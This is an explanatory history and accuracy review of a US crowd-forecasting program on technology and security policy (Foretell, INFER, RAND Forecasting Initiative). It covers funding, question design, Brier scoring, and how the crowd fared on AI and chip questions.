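# Foretell, INFER and the RAND Forecasting Initiative: the record of a US crowd-forecasting program, 2020 to 2026

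## What was the program, and who ran it from 2020 to its end?

Foretell was a crowd-forecasting program on technology and security policy. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, started it in June 2020. In January 2022 it became INFER, run by Cultivate Labs, a company that builds forecasting software, and the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS). RAND, the policy research organization, took it over in February 2024, renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative that September, and ended it in 2026. The basic activity hardly changed. Volunteers, some paid forecasters and eventually RAND staff used a website to estimate the probabilities of future events, and the site combined their estimates for each event into one figure meant for US policymakers and analysts.

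Crowd forecasting estimates the probability of an event without relying on a single expert. Each participant gives a probability, say 70 percent, that something will happen by a certain date, usually adds a few lines of reasoning, and revises the number as news comes in. The organizers combine these numbers into a crowd forecast, in the simplest case by averaging them, so that one person's overconfidence and another's excess caution partly cancel out. Unlike a poll, crowd forecasting asks people what they expect rather than what they want, and unlike a prediction market, it involves no trading. Maryland Today's *Project Seeks the Wisdom—and Foresight—of the Crowd* described INFER in its first months, when recent questions included the June price of a ton of aluminum and whether Republika Srpska would secede from Bosnia-Herzegovina. Adam Russell, then ARLIS's chief scientist, told the magazine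 that experts are necessary for technical explanation but that expertise "is not a good predictor of being right" about what comes next.

The best-known evidence for that view comes from Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a forecasting tournament that also inspired the program. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran ACE from 2011 to 2015. Five research teams recruited forecasters, asked them the same geopolitical questions, and sent IARPA a combined probability for each question every day. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania, won by such a margin that IARPA dropped the other teams after two years. Its organizers briefly trained volunteers in probability, put some of them in teams, gave more weight to people with good records, and then pushed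 the weighted average closer to 0 or 100 percent. Foretell and its successors also used teams, leaderboards and a select group of top performers. Open Philanthropy funded both Tetlock and, later, INFER. Its *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting* (2016) records a $500,000 grant for Tetlock's work.

### Foretell at CSET, 2020 to 2022

CSET wanted its crowd's short-term forecasts to help answer broader, longer-term questions. Its launch post, *Introducing Foretell* (2020), asked what the technology-security landscape would look like in 2025. That question is too vague to score, so the staff broke it down in steps. They began with a scenario, a broad picture of some part of the world three to seven years out, such as a new Cold War between the United States and China. Under it they listed predictors, plain-language signs of movement toward the scenario, such as rising US-China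 tensions. Each predictor then needed several metrics, which were quantities or events that people could forecast over the next three to 18 months and check afterwards. For rising tensions, CSET suggested total US-China trade by the end of 2020, or the likelihood of military conflict in the South China Sea by September of that year. Every forecast question on the site was one of these metrics.

Subject-matter experts from inside and outside CSET proposed the scenarios and predictors. Anyone could suggest a metric, and anyone who registered could forecast. CSET did not name a funder for the pilot in its launch post. The center had opened in 2019 largely with Open Philanthropy money, but that does not establish which budget paid for Foretell.

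### INFER at Maryland, 2022 to 2024

On 31 January 2022, Russell (2022) told Foretell's users in *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking* that their site was now part of INFER, short for Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk. ARLIS, a university center funded by the US government, would run INFER with Cultivate Labs. The biggest change was that US government policymakers would now define the questions, starting with American competitiveness in AI, advanced computing, biotechnology and the effects of climate change. More than 2,000 people had taken part in Foretell by then, and they could sign in to the new site with their old accounts.

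Funding is best documented for this stage. Open Philanthropy recommended $7,993,780 over two years to ARLIS for two forecasting platforms, in a project led by Russell. Good Ventures' *Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security — Forecasting Platforms* (2021) dates the award to September 2021, four months before the public announcement. The grant was for more than the public website. Russell described that site as one of several that the program would operate, and RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) later wrote that one goal had been to expand to classified government sites. Open Philanthropy's AI governance team handled forecasting grants at the time, as the organization explained when it set up a separate forecasting program.

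INFER, like Foretell, was open to the public. Participants needed no background in a subject and chose which questions to answer. A smaller group, the Pro Forecasters, earned a few hundred dollars a month, according to Maryland Today. One of them, Nicole Catanzarite, who had a doctorate in neuroscience and cognitive science, said many early participants had come from public policy.

### RAND, 2024 to 2026

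RAND and Cultivate Labs formed a partnership in February 2024. The site kept the name INFER for some months and described the program as "led by RAND with support from Cultivate Labs." The RAND Forecasting Initiative launched in September. The announcement did not explain why ARLIS had given up the program. The change put the program back under Jason Matheny, RAND's president, who had been the founding director of CSET and, before that, the director of IARPA.

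The money again came from Open Philanthropy, this time through its forecasting team. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Forecasting Platform* (2024) records an August 2024 gift of $3.4 million over two years. Formally, Matheny could spend it at his discretion, and he assigned it to the platform. The ARLIS grant had covered two years from September 2021, so it is unclear who paid for the months on either side of the handover. According to RAND (2025), the initiative was a methods center in RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division. The division's other donors included Founders Pledge, Longview and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, but RAND does not break down their gifts by center.

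Questions now started with RAND researchers and the policymakers they supported. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), a researcher or official brought a broad issue to the staff, who scoped it and broke it into smaller questions that people could forecast and that would have a definite answer. The program called this issue decomposition. It was similar to CSET's scenarios and metrics, but it started from a client's request rather than a think tank's picture of 2025.

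RAND staff joined the outside forecasters in September 2024. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND’s 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024) counts 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions that year from participants in 66 countries, 43 percent of whom belonged to one of 114 teams. Fifty of the participants were Pro Forecasters. By the 2025 season, a Pro earned $200 a month for eight to ten hours of work, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RFI Pro Forecaster Program*, which comes to $20 to $25 an hour. RAND also hired six of the Pros as adjuncts to coach its own analysts, and paid team leads who kept at least ten people forecasting each month. After a student contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, RAND told the winners that it would contact some of them about becoming Pros.

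The staff wanted forecasters' rationales to reflect human reasoning because, they said, government readers regularly received the rationales in reports. Forecasters could use ChatGPT and similar tools for research if they credited them, but under the RAND Forecasting Initiative's rules a rationale that looked machine-written could be removed, and repeat offenders could lose their accounts.

No announcement of a closing date by RAND can be traced, but surviving pages show that the platform closed between early March and August 2026. In February 2026 the RAND Forecasting Initiative site was still opening questions, including whether China would hold military exercises close to Taiwan's shore by 31 July and how much snow would fall on Washington that month. A page from the site's *Forecasted Questions* shows a forecast of 17 February as 15 days old, so the platform was still running in early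 March. By August only a read-only archive remained. The notice at the top of the archive states that the RAND Forecasting Initiative "has concluded" but gives no reason, and RAND does not seem to have published one elsewhere. The two-year gift of August 2024 would have run out at about this time, but no public statement connects it to the closure.

According to the archive, 3,433 forecasters made 200,901 forecasts and wrote 183,752 rationales over seven seasons, one for each year from 2020 to 2026. The program published 409 questions and scored 298 of them. The archive has no explanation for the other 111, though some were presumably still open when the program ended. One, on whether human bioengineering would cause a major biological event, was due to run until 2030. If Russell's figure of 2,000 was counted the same way as the archive's total, more than half of the forecasters joined while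 CSET was in charge.

### How a question worked

A question from Foretell's first season, now archived as the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of the combined revenue of the top five semiconductor manufacturing* (2020), illustrates the whole process. The US government was considering tighter export controls, and CSET wanted to know how much the leading makers of chip-manufacturing equipment depended on Chinese customers. The five companies were Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. Forecasters assigned probabilities to five ranges for China's share of the companies' combined 2021 revenue. The question was a metric for a planned scenario on the future of the semiconductor industry, and was grouped with others on US chip exports and Chinese chip imports.

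The question opened on 4 December 2020 and closed on 20 April 2021, more than eight months before the end of the year it covered. It drew 84 forecasts from 63 people, well below the archive's average of about 490 forecasts per published question.

The site then combined those forecasts into one distribution, updated daily. The RAND Forecasting Initiative team wrote in 2024 that the crowd forecast would start as a plain mean and later give more weight to forecasters with better records. For the chip question, the archive gives only the output of the program's "primary aggregation method," so the exact method used in 2021 is uncertain.

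The staff resolved questions, meaning they officially decided how each had turned out, under rules they had posted beforehand. For this question, they named the companies' quarterly and annual filings as the source and warned that KLA's figures would run only to June 2021. A question's background text could add detail for borderline cases, but the staff made the final decision. They resolved this question on 25 May 2022, 13 months after the last forecast, finding that China's share was above 25 percent and no higher than 30 percent.

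For scoring, the program used the Brier score, a measure that weather forecasters also use. It takes the gap between the probability on each answer and what happened (1 for the answer that came true, 0 for the others), squares each gap and adds them up:

Brier score = Σ (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one, complete certainty in a wrong answer, scores 2. Applied to the crowd's final forecast on the chip question, the sum looks like this:

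| China's share of revenue | Final crowd forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 20% | 4% | 0 | 0.0016 |
| 20% to 25% | 14% | 0 | 0.0196 |
| Over 25%, up to 30% | 44% | 1 | 0.3136 |
| Over 30%, up to 35% | 29% | 0 | 0.0841 |
| Over 35% | 8% | 0 | 0.0064 |
| Total | 99% (rounding) | | 0.4253 |

Someone with no idea of the answer, who put 20 percent on each range, would have scored 0.80. The crowd's 0.43 is clearly better, though nearly three quarters of its penalty comes from the 56 points of probability it didn't put on the right answer. The 0.43 covers only the last day. The program appears to have scored people day by day, since a forecaster who quit a question received no scores for later days. The crowd's score for the full period could be higher or lower.

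Because the Brier score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, the plain mean of several forecasts never scores worse than those forecasts do on average, whatever the outcome, though it can easily score worse than the best of them. For example, if three people put 50, 70 and 90 percent on an event that then happens, their Brier scores are 0.50, 0.18 and 0.02, which average 0.23. Their mean forecast, 70 percent, scores 0.18.

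The plain Brier score also ignores the order of the answers. It penalizes the 29 percent on the neighboring range as much as it would have penalized 29 percent on "less than 20%," even though the neighboring range was closer to the correct answer. Some tournaments correct for this by splitting the scale at each boundary, scoring each split as a yes-or-no question and averaging the results. By that method the crowd's final forecast would score about 0.09, against 0.20 for the even guess. The program's FAQ mentions no special rule for ordered answers, and the archive labels the chip question "multiple choice," so the platform probably computed a score of 0.43, but this isn't certain.

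The leaderboards used a different measure, the relative Brier score, which compares a forecaster's Brier score with those of other forecasters on the same questions. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the crowd. This is a fair way to rank people, because participants chose their own questions and could otherwise have climbed the table by sticking to easy ones. But it doesn't show how accurate the forecasts were. In the simplest version, which subtracts the crowd's score from the forecaster's, someone who scores 0.10 when the crowd scores 0.30 gets −0.20. Someone who scores 1.00 when the crowd scores 1.20 also gets −0.20, although on a question with five possible answers, both the forecaster and the crowd would have done better by giving each answer an equal probability. A season's leaderboard would therefore look much the same whether the crowd's forecasts were good or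 bad overall.

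## How accurate was the crowd overall?

The crowd did clearly better than a statistical projection in the one accuracy test for which the program published full figures. That test covered 16 questions from Foretell's first months. For later years, the public evidence is a few outside measurements, most of them on a handful of questions, and scores that rank forecasters against each other.

### The 16-metric test

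In March 2021 CSET compared the crowd's forecasts with statistical projections on the 16 metrics that had past data and had resolved by then. The projections came from exponential smoothing, a standard method that extends past data forward and gives more weight to recent values. They did not take news into account, so the crowd's forecasts should have been closer to the results if the crowd had useful knowledge beyond the past data.

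Trade in dollars and job advertisements in percent can't be averaged, so the test needed a common scale. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, had proposed one five months earlier, which they called trend departure:

Trend departure = (value − projection) / width of the projection's 95 percent confidence interval

The interval is the range that should contain the value 95 percent of the time, according to the method. It is narrow for a metric that has moved steadily and wide for an erratic one, so the same gap is a larger departure for a steady metric. US-China trade in 2019 was $109 billion below its projection. Dividing that gap by the interval's width, $71 billion, gives a departure of 1.5. For 2021 the crowd expected a larger shortfall, $142 billion, but the unusual 2019 figure had widened the interval to $156 billion, so the departure was only 0.9.

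CSET used trade in 2020 as its worked example. The interval was $151 billion wide.

| | Value | Distance from projection | Trend departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | $635 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Crowd's mean forecast | $510 billion | −$125 billion | −0.8 |
| Actual result | $560 billion | −$75 billion | −0.5 |

The projection's error is the size of the actual departure, 0.5. The crowd's error is the gap between its departure and the actual one, about 0.3, which equals its $50 billion miss divided by the width of the interval. The crowd expected too steep a fall but came closer than the projection.

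Repeating the previous year's figure would have beaten both. Trade in 2019 had also been $560 billion, according to Page and colleagues, so the error would have been about zero. CSET did not report how that rule would have done on the other 15 metrics. It would have been a useful second benchmark, because a projection that extends a trend can do badly when the trend has just changed.

Across all 16 metrics, the crowd's mean error was 0.28 and the projection's was 0.54. CSET also compared them metric by metric, counting a difference of less than 0.1 as a tie. The crowd won nine, lost two and tied five. If the two methods had been equally good and the metrics independent, the crowd would have won at least nine of the 11 decided cases only about 3 percent of the time. The metrics probably weren't independent, though, since several of them measured technology funding or AI research over much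 the same period.

Much of the margin came from the share of software engineering jobs that allowed remote work. This metric ended 1.6 interval widths above its projection, and the crowd missed it by only 0.1. It supplies about a third of the crowd's total advantage. Past data gave no hint of the pandemic, while forecasters in 2020 were living through it. The only other metric with a departure above 1 was the share of O-1 visas, for people of extraordinary ability, that went to Chinese nationals. There the crowd's error was 0.8 and the projection's 1.5. Recalculating from the rounded figures for each metric gives these means:

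| Metrics included | Crowd's mean error | Projection's mean error |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Without remote software jobs | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Without remote software jobs and O-1 visas | 0.24 | 0.40 |

The crowd stays ahead throughout, but the two big surprises account for half of its advantage. (The 0.27 differs from the published 0.28 because of rounding.)

These figures correct one apparent misprint in CSET's table. For the ratio of AI publications to job postings, the table lists a projection error of 0.5, but the actual departure in the same row is −0.9, and the two should be equal in size. The published mean of 0.54 can be reproduced only with 0.9, so the misprint does not affect the headline result.

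CSET wanted a tool that would warn policymakers when a trend was about to break, so the forecasts can also be judged as warnings. CSET classed a departure of at least 0.3 from the projection as moderate, though it acknowledged that this threshold was arbitrary. Of the 16 metrics, 12 departed by at least that much. The crowd had forecast a departure of at least 0.3 in the right direction for eight of them, and it raised no false alarms on the other four metrics. Two of its four misses concerned facial recognition, and the other two were right at the 0.3 threshold. This is a good result for a warning tool, but 16 cases are too few to establish a reliable hit rate.

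CSET itself cautioned that the sample was small and that the forecasts covered periods of different lengths. It also noted that some questions had stayed open during the period they asked about, so late forecasters could have seen part of the answer. For the questions most at risk, the staff recalculated the crowd's forecast as of an earlier date and found no material difference. They also promised to close future questions before the forecast period began.

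Timing may have affected the result on the trade question. In October 2020, Page and colleagues reported a crowd forecast of $491 billion for that year, $19 billion lower than the forecast used in the test. With the October figure, the crowd's error would have been 0.46 against the projection's 0.50, which is a tie under CSET's rule instead of a win.

The test also scored only the crowd's mean estimate of each quantity, so it didn't measure calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, and the same holds for other probabilities. An official who reads that a conflict has a 10 percent chance needs to know how often events happen when the source gives them that chance.

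### The Pro Forecasters against the crowd

After 2021, the program's publications on accuracy were mostly about its Pro Forecasters. INFER's *Pro Forecasters* (2022) reported that the first 50 Pros had been more accurate than the broader Foretell crowd in 2021, with some of the largest margins on China and technology. The Pros' team finished second among all teams in the 2022 season, with a relative Brier score of −1.04, according to INFER's *How our 2023 Pro Forecasters earned their spot* (2023). For the 2023 season, INFER's *Looking back* (2023) reported that 85 Pros had improved their relative score by 0.447 points. In 2024 the RAND Forecasting Initiative wrote that its 50 Pros had "outperformed the crowd consistently," and illustrated this with a chart of their relative score.

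These results are decent evidence that the program could pick good forecasters. INFER chose most of the 2022 Pros for their accuracy and participation in 2021, and as a group they again did better than the rest in a new season, which luck alone would not explain. Pay may also have helped, since it committed the Pros to forecasting regularly.

The Pros' relative scores are much weaker evidence of the crowd's accuracy, because they leave out how well or badly everyone did. The Pros also made up much of the crowd they were measured against. INFER's *A look back at 2022 and where we're headed* (2022) reports that they made nearly 20,000 of the season's roughly 33,000 forecasts, about 60 percent, although they were fewer than a tenth of active forecasters. The crowd forecast that went to officials therefore contained a good deal of the Pros' judgment. Beating the other participants is also easier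 than beating their combined forecast.

The size of the Pros' lead is also hard to judge, because the program's relative scores were running totals over resolved questions, and INFER did not say how many questions were behind the −1.04. If there were 100, for example, the Pros' average lead was about 0.01 a question. That would be tiny on a scale where a 50 percent guess on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

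A running total falls steadily even when a team's lead over the crowd stays the same. INFER described the 0.447-point change in 2023 as a bump in accuracy over the season, but if it was a change in the running total, it shows only that the Pros kept beating the crowd, not that they got better.

Samotsvety, a team outside the Pro program made up of Nuño Sempere, Misha Yagudin and Eli Lifland, won the first two seasons. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* gives its 2021 score as −3.259, compared with −0.889 for the second-best team and −0.267 for the Pros. These totals grow with the number of questions answered, so their ratios don't measure relative accuracy.

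The team's repeat win is better evidence of skill than its first. In November 2020, Pineda (2020) noted in *The Making of a Top Forecaster* that more than 500 people had accuracy scores based on only 20 questions, and that Foretell was "still a long way" from being able to identify superforecasters. Some of those people were bound to score very well by chance. Sempere was already at the top of the leaderboard, and the team was meeting on Sundays to debate two questions its members had researched separately. The team won again in 2021 by a wide margin, which is hard to explain by luck.

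Samotsvety's lead also suggests that taking a plain mean of the forecasts wasted some of the forecasters' skill. INFER said in its August 2022 FAQ that it planned to weight forecasters by track record, but no published comparison of the two methods could be found.

### Scores from outside the program

AI researchers have used the program's questions to test forecasting systems, which produced a rare absolute score for its crowd. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Halawi, Zhang and colleagues compared an AI system with the crowds on five forecasting sites, using 914 yes-or-no questions published after 1 June 2023. They scored each crowd's forecast at up to five dates while a question was open and averaged the results. Their version of the Brier score counts only the squared error on "yes," so it runs from 0 to 1 and a 50 percent guess scores 0.25. The program's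 own version gives twice that score for the same forecast.

| Site | Test questions | Crowd's Brier score (0 to 1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 275 | 0.104 |
| Polymarket | 300 | 0.127 |
| Good Judgment Open | 38 | 0.157 |
| Manifold | 297 | 0.200 |
| INFER | 4 | 0.310 |
| All five | 914 | 0.149 |

INFER's crowd came last, and did worse than someone who answered 50 percent every time. But four questions are far too few to judge its accuracy. If the crowd gave one event a 10 percent chance and it happened, that question alone would add 0.20 to the average score. The paper gives a standard error of 0.086, so a range of two standard errors runs from about 0.14 to 0.48 and includes the average for all five sites. Even that range is too narrow because it treats repeated forecasts on the same question as independent, a problem Halawi and colleagues acknowledge for their standard errors in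 general.

The researchers had another 102 INFER questions, but they used them to train and tune their system. Even a larger sample wouldn't have made the comparison entirely fair, because the sites ask different questions, and a site with many near-certain outcomes gets better scores without having better forecasters.

Despite its size, ForecastBench, a continuing benchmark for AI forecasting, contains little about this crowd. When Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) described it in *ForecastBench*, only 18 of its 2,060 questions from forecasting sites and prediction markets came from the RAND platform. Until a question from any of these sources resolves, the benchmark scores an AI system by how close its forecast is to the crowd's. This is a sensible stopgap for scoring AI, but it assumes the crowd is accurate.

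Later work with ForecastBench has the same problem of scale. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy 2026) tested AI systems on 400 ForecastBench questions, of which only ten came from RAND, and all ten resolved "no." Forecasting 5 percent on each of the ten would have earned a near-perfect Brier score of 0.0025, even without reading the questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026) gives the largest pooled figure, a Brier score of 0.077 for crowd forecasts and market prices together on 3,175 resolved questions, measured on the day AI forecasts were due. The pool includes the program's questions but Dominus doesn't score them separately. About half of the pool's questions had forecasts within five points of 0 or 100 percent, so many were nearly settled already.

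INFER (2023) announced that it and Cosmic Bazaar, the British government's forecasting program, would post identical questions on biofuels, AI and the future of the internet. A direct comparison on these questions could have avoided the problem of unequal questions. Cosmic Bazaar had 2,000 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries, so the comparison could have tested INFER's mostly public crowd against one inside government.

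INFER published a leaderboard of individuals, ranked by relative Brier score on at most six questions. Seven of the 20 people listed had answered only one. In its year-end review, INFER wrote that it had gained "comparative insight," but it gave no score for either crowd. It also wrote in the review that its forecasters and attendees at the Phoenix Challenge, a Pentagon-funded seminar, had strikingly different expectations about the immediate risks of AI, but it did not report which group turned out to be right.

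In 2020 Page and colleagues said they would use the rest of the pilot to study the crowd's accuracy relative to subject-matter experts, but no such study seems to have been published. In 2024 RAND researchers were comparing the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND analysts in a project on Chinese chipmaking, but no published scores from that comparison could be found either.

### No full accuracy report

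As far as the public record shows, the program never published a full report on the crowd's accuracy or calibration. In 2022 INFER built a measure of each crowd forecast's "reliability" by benchmarking the forecast against the site's other questions. The measure was meant to help readers of a forecast, and INFER did not publish a check of the measure against outcomes.

Such reports exist elsewhere. Metaculus analyzed all the AI forecasts on its site and defended its Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions against the charge that it was close to chance. That score isn't impressive, since always guessing 50 percent would get 0.25, but publishing it gave critics a specific figure to dispute.

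A similar analysis of Foretell and its successors is still possible, because RAND preserved the outcomes of all 298 scored questions and the history of the crowd forecast on each. An analyst could take the forecast at a fixed point, such as halfway through the time each question was open, compute an overall Brier score and compare it with simple benchmarks. Using the last day's forecast would overstate the crowd's accuracy, because by then some answers were nearly known.

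Calibration would be harder to measure. If 30 of the questions had forecasts near 70 percent, a perfectly calibrated crowd would be right on average if 21 of those events happened, but chance alone would often make the number 18 or 24. Serious overconfidence could therefore be detected from the archive, but smaller errors would be hard to distinguish from luck.

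## How did it do on questions about AI and chips?

On most of the AI questions with a known outcome, the crowd gave the highest probability to what happened. But hardly any of these questions were about what AI systems would be able to do, and the crowd was wrong on the one that came closest. There is less evidence on chips. In the one study that compared the crowd with a panel of experts, on Chinese chipmaking machines, the experts were slightly more accurate.

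### What the program asked about AI

The staff treated AI mainly as a competition between countries. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence*, the page that grouped the AI questions in 2024, presented the issue as whether the US advantage would grow or shrink. Another description of the topic on the site listed research, microelectronics, software and skilled workers as the fields of competition.

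Under CSET, forecasters answered questions on topics such as job postings that required machine learning and Defense Department grants for AI research. In 2022 INFER added questions on publications, patents, open-source software and workers' skills. It planned to settle most of them with data from the AI Policy Observatory of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. After ChatGPT appeared, the questions shifted toward regulation and disinformation. One participant's RAND Forecasting Initiative profile lists questions on whether social networks would label posts as potentially written by AI, and whether the BBC or *The New York Times* would publish only photos and videos with a digital record of their origin.

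Of the 20 or so AI questions whose wording is known, only one depended on how well an AI system performed. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by* (2024), forecasters predicted whether a Chinese model would reach the top three on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Even this question measured performance only relative to competitors, so a Chinese model could have climbed because American models had stalled.

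The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-generated film or episode be released by Netflix* (2023) came close to being a question about AI capability, since a streaming service could hardly release a 20-minute AI-generated film unless the technology could make one. None of the known questions was about whether a model would reach a particular benchmark score or complete a particular task.

This count is incomplete. By about September 2024, one forecaster had answered 21 questions in the AI topic alone, and the program had filed many of its earlier AI questions under other topics, so the total is probably well above 20. Some of the questions missing from this count may have been about AI capabilities.

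### How the AI questions turned out

The table lists the 11 questions that turned up in searches for AI-related wording and had both a final crowd forecast and an outcome. They are not a random sample. The Brier scores are calculated from the archive's rounded percentages, on the program's scale of 0 to 2. The last column shows the score a forecaster would get by giving every possible answer the same probability.

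| Question | Final crowd forecast | Outcome | Brier score | Even guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US job postings requiring machine learning, July to September 2020 | 38% on 35,000 to 50,000 | 35,000 to 50,000 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| US demand for AI skills at 3.2% or more, December 2022 | 2% yes | No | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| US rank in AI skills, 2022 | 57% on third | Fourth or lower | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Second place in citations of high-impact AI papers, 2022 | 59% on the EU | EU | 0.27 | 0.80 |
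| AI publications from EU institutions, 2022 | 84% on 3,000 or more | 3,000 or more | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| China's share of contributions to leading AI projects on GitHub, 2022 | 57% on under 22% | Under 22% | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Public release of GPT-5 in 2023 | 2% yes | No | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| A country blocks OpenAI's models, June to October 2023 | 3% yes | No (inferred) | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Meta reports a language model in an influence operation, 2023 | 16% yes | No | 0.05 | 0.50 |
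| World ID sign-ups by 1 September 2023 | 98% on under 4 million | 2.27 million | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Chinese model in Chatbot Arena's top three, asked in October 2024 | 30% yes | Yes | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Mean | | | 0.29 | 0.62 |

The crowd's favorite answer was correct on nine of the 11 questions, and the crowd's mean score is less than half that of the even guess. The two misses account for over 60 percent of the crowd's total penalty.

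Several of the questions the crowd got right were easy. World ID, a system for proving that an online user is human, had 1.8 million sign-ups when its question opened, and that number would have had to more than double in three months to leave the lowest range. The background text for the GPT-5 question reported that OpenAI's chief executive had denied that work on the model had begun. In May 2023, *INFER forecasters* (Frick 2023) told readers not to expect GPT-5 soon, and OpenAI released it only in August 2025. Without the four questions on which the crowd was at least 97 percent sure, its mean score rises to 0.45, which is still better than the 0.67 for the even guess. This is a harsh test, because it removes only questions the crowd got right.

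The outcome of the OpenAI question is inferred from one participant's Brier score, which was 1.6 worse than the crowd's. The crowd put the chance that a country would block the models at 3 percent. If a country had blocked them, the crowd would have scored about 1.9, and since the worst possible score is 2, no participant could have scored 1.6 worse. So there was apparently no ban, and the participant must have expected one.

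The final forecasts also make the crowd look better than it was, because they came so late. The 2022 questions that relied on OECD data closed on 1 January 2023, after the year they covered had ended, though the figures that would decide them had not yet been published. On the Meta question, the crowd didn't favor "no" until 30 June 2023, more than three weeks after the question opened, and the 16 percent in the table doesn't reflect that early mistake.

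The Meta question also shows how much can depend on wording. Meta's second-quarter report described a Turkish influence operation whose fake accounts had profile photos probably made with AI. INFER ruled in October that images did not count because the question was about language models. An official who saw only the "no" could have concluded that influence operations on Meta's platforms had not used generative AI that year.

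The four questions from 2023 probably belonged to INFER's *Mission* (2023), a challenge on the future of AI that ran from 16 May to 31 July, but the only evidence is their timing and subjects. Anyone who forecast on every eligible question entered a drawing for three $250 prizes, with an extra entry for each forecast, so the prizes rewarded activity rather than accuracy. The question about blocking OpenAI's models drew 184 people and 675 forecasts, both about three times the site's average. INFER also invited AI strategists from industry to answer the same questions, and INFER's *2023 in review* describes a closing meetup with forecasters from Google. No comparison of the two groups' forecasts seems to have been published.

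The crowd's misses are more informative than its easy hits. One miss was on where the United States would place in a ranking of countries by AI skills, based on LinkedIn profiles. In *New question release*, Burton (2022) told forecasters that India had come first for three years while the United States moved between second and third. The crowd put a 77 percent probability on the United States finishing second or third again, but the country finished fourth or lower.

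The crowd also forecast whether a Chinese model would reach the top three on Chatbot Arena within 12 months of each forecast. It put the chance at about 27 percent at the end of October 2024, 24 percent in late November, and only 30 percent by 23 January 2025. That day DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took third place, less than four months after the question opened. A single miss at 30 percent doesn't show that the forecast was unreasonable, but this was a direct test of whether the US lead was shrinking, which was what the program most wanted to know about AI.

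INFER suspended two questions from 2022, on AI patents and on articles in leading journals, and their pages show no outcome. Both depended on continued data from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of research publications.

### Chips

The program regularly asked about the chip trade. Participants' profiles on the RAND Forecasting Initiative site list scored questions on US exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, and on Chinese imports of both. Another profile lists questions on how many integrated circuits China would produce that year and which companies would start volume production of 3-nanometer chips. The profiles do not give the crowd's forecasts.

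The best available evidence comes from only one question, about equipment makers' revenue from China. The crowd clearly beat an even guess on it, and because the question closed so early, the crowd had much less help from late information than on most of the AI questions.

### Three pictures of 2025

CSET's method was meant to get more out of such questions by combining them. In June 2020 Aiken and Page (2020), in *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today*, described three scenarios that differed in the level of US-China tensions and the fortunes of the US AI industry:

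- **Domestic & Securitized:** Tensions are high and the AI industry is weak. A lasting economic slump has dried up private money for speculative AI projects, and defense funding has grown.
- **Virtually Integrated:** Tensions are low and the industry is booming. Technology companies hire remote workers around the world, and trade has recovered.
- **Tense Economic-Security Balance:** Tensions are high and the industry is booming. Companies want foreign talent and free trade, which brings them into conflict with the government's security policies.

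They left out the fourth combination, low tensions with a weak industry, which CSET judged unlikely after consulting experts.

To find out which scenario was becoming more likely, the staff chose predictors of each scenario and then metrics for each predictor. For rising US-China tensions, Page and colleagues used four metrics: lower trade, fewer O visas for Chinese nationals, a more unfavorable US view of China, and more Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. The crowd, then about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students, expected departures from trend of 0.9, 1.1, 0.5 and 0 in these directions. The average departure for the predictor was 0.6. Giving trade half the weight and the incursions a tenth would have raised it to 0.8, so the result depended partly on a judgment about how much each metric mattered.

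Choosing metrics also required judgment. CSET measured the openness of AI research by the ratio of companies' AI publications to their job postings for researchers. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *The U.S. AI Industry’s Demand for AI-Skilled Researchers Is Increasing* acknowledged that a falling ratio could mean that companies were publishing less of their work or doing a different kind of research.

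By October 2020, CSET had forecasts for five predictors:

| Predictor | Expected trend departure | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Economic-Security Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China tensions | 0.6 | For | Against | For |
| Defense Department AI research funding | 0.2 | For | Against | For |
| Commercial AI research investment | 0.2 | Against | For | For |
| Skilled migration | −0.3 | For | Against | Not used |
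| Remote technology jobs | 5.2 | Against | For | Not used |

Page and colleagues concluded that the two high-tension scenarios were in a close contest, and that commercial investment mildly favored Tense Economic-Security Balance. This support was weak, because the departure for commercial investment was 0.2, below the 0.3 that CSET later used as its threshold for a moderate departure. The departure for defense funding was also below 0.3.

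The largest departure by far was on remote jobs, and it pointed to Virtually Integrated, the scenario Page and colleagues considered least likely. Adding the departures that favor each scenario and subtracting those against it gives 4.3 for Virtually Integrated, 1.0 for Tense Economic-Security Balance and −4.3 for Domestic & Securitized. Page and colleagues declined to calculate such totals because, with so few metrics, doing so would have magnified any errors in choosing and weighting the metrics. That was sensible, but it means the ranking of the scenarios came from the staff's reading of the table as well as from the crowd.

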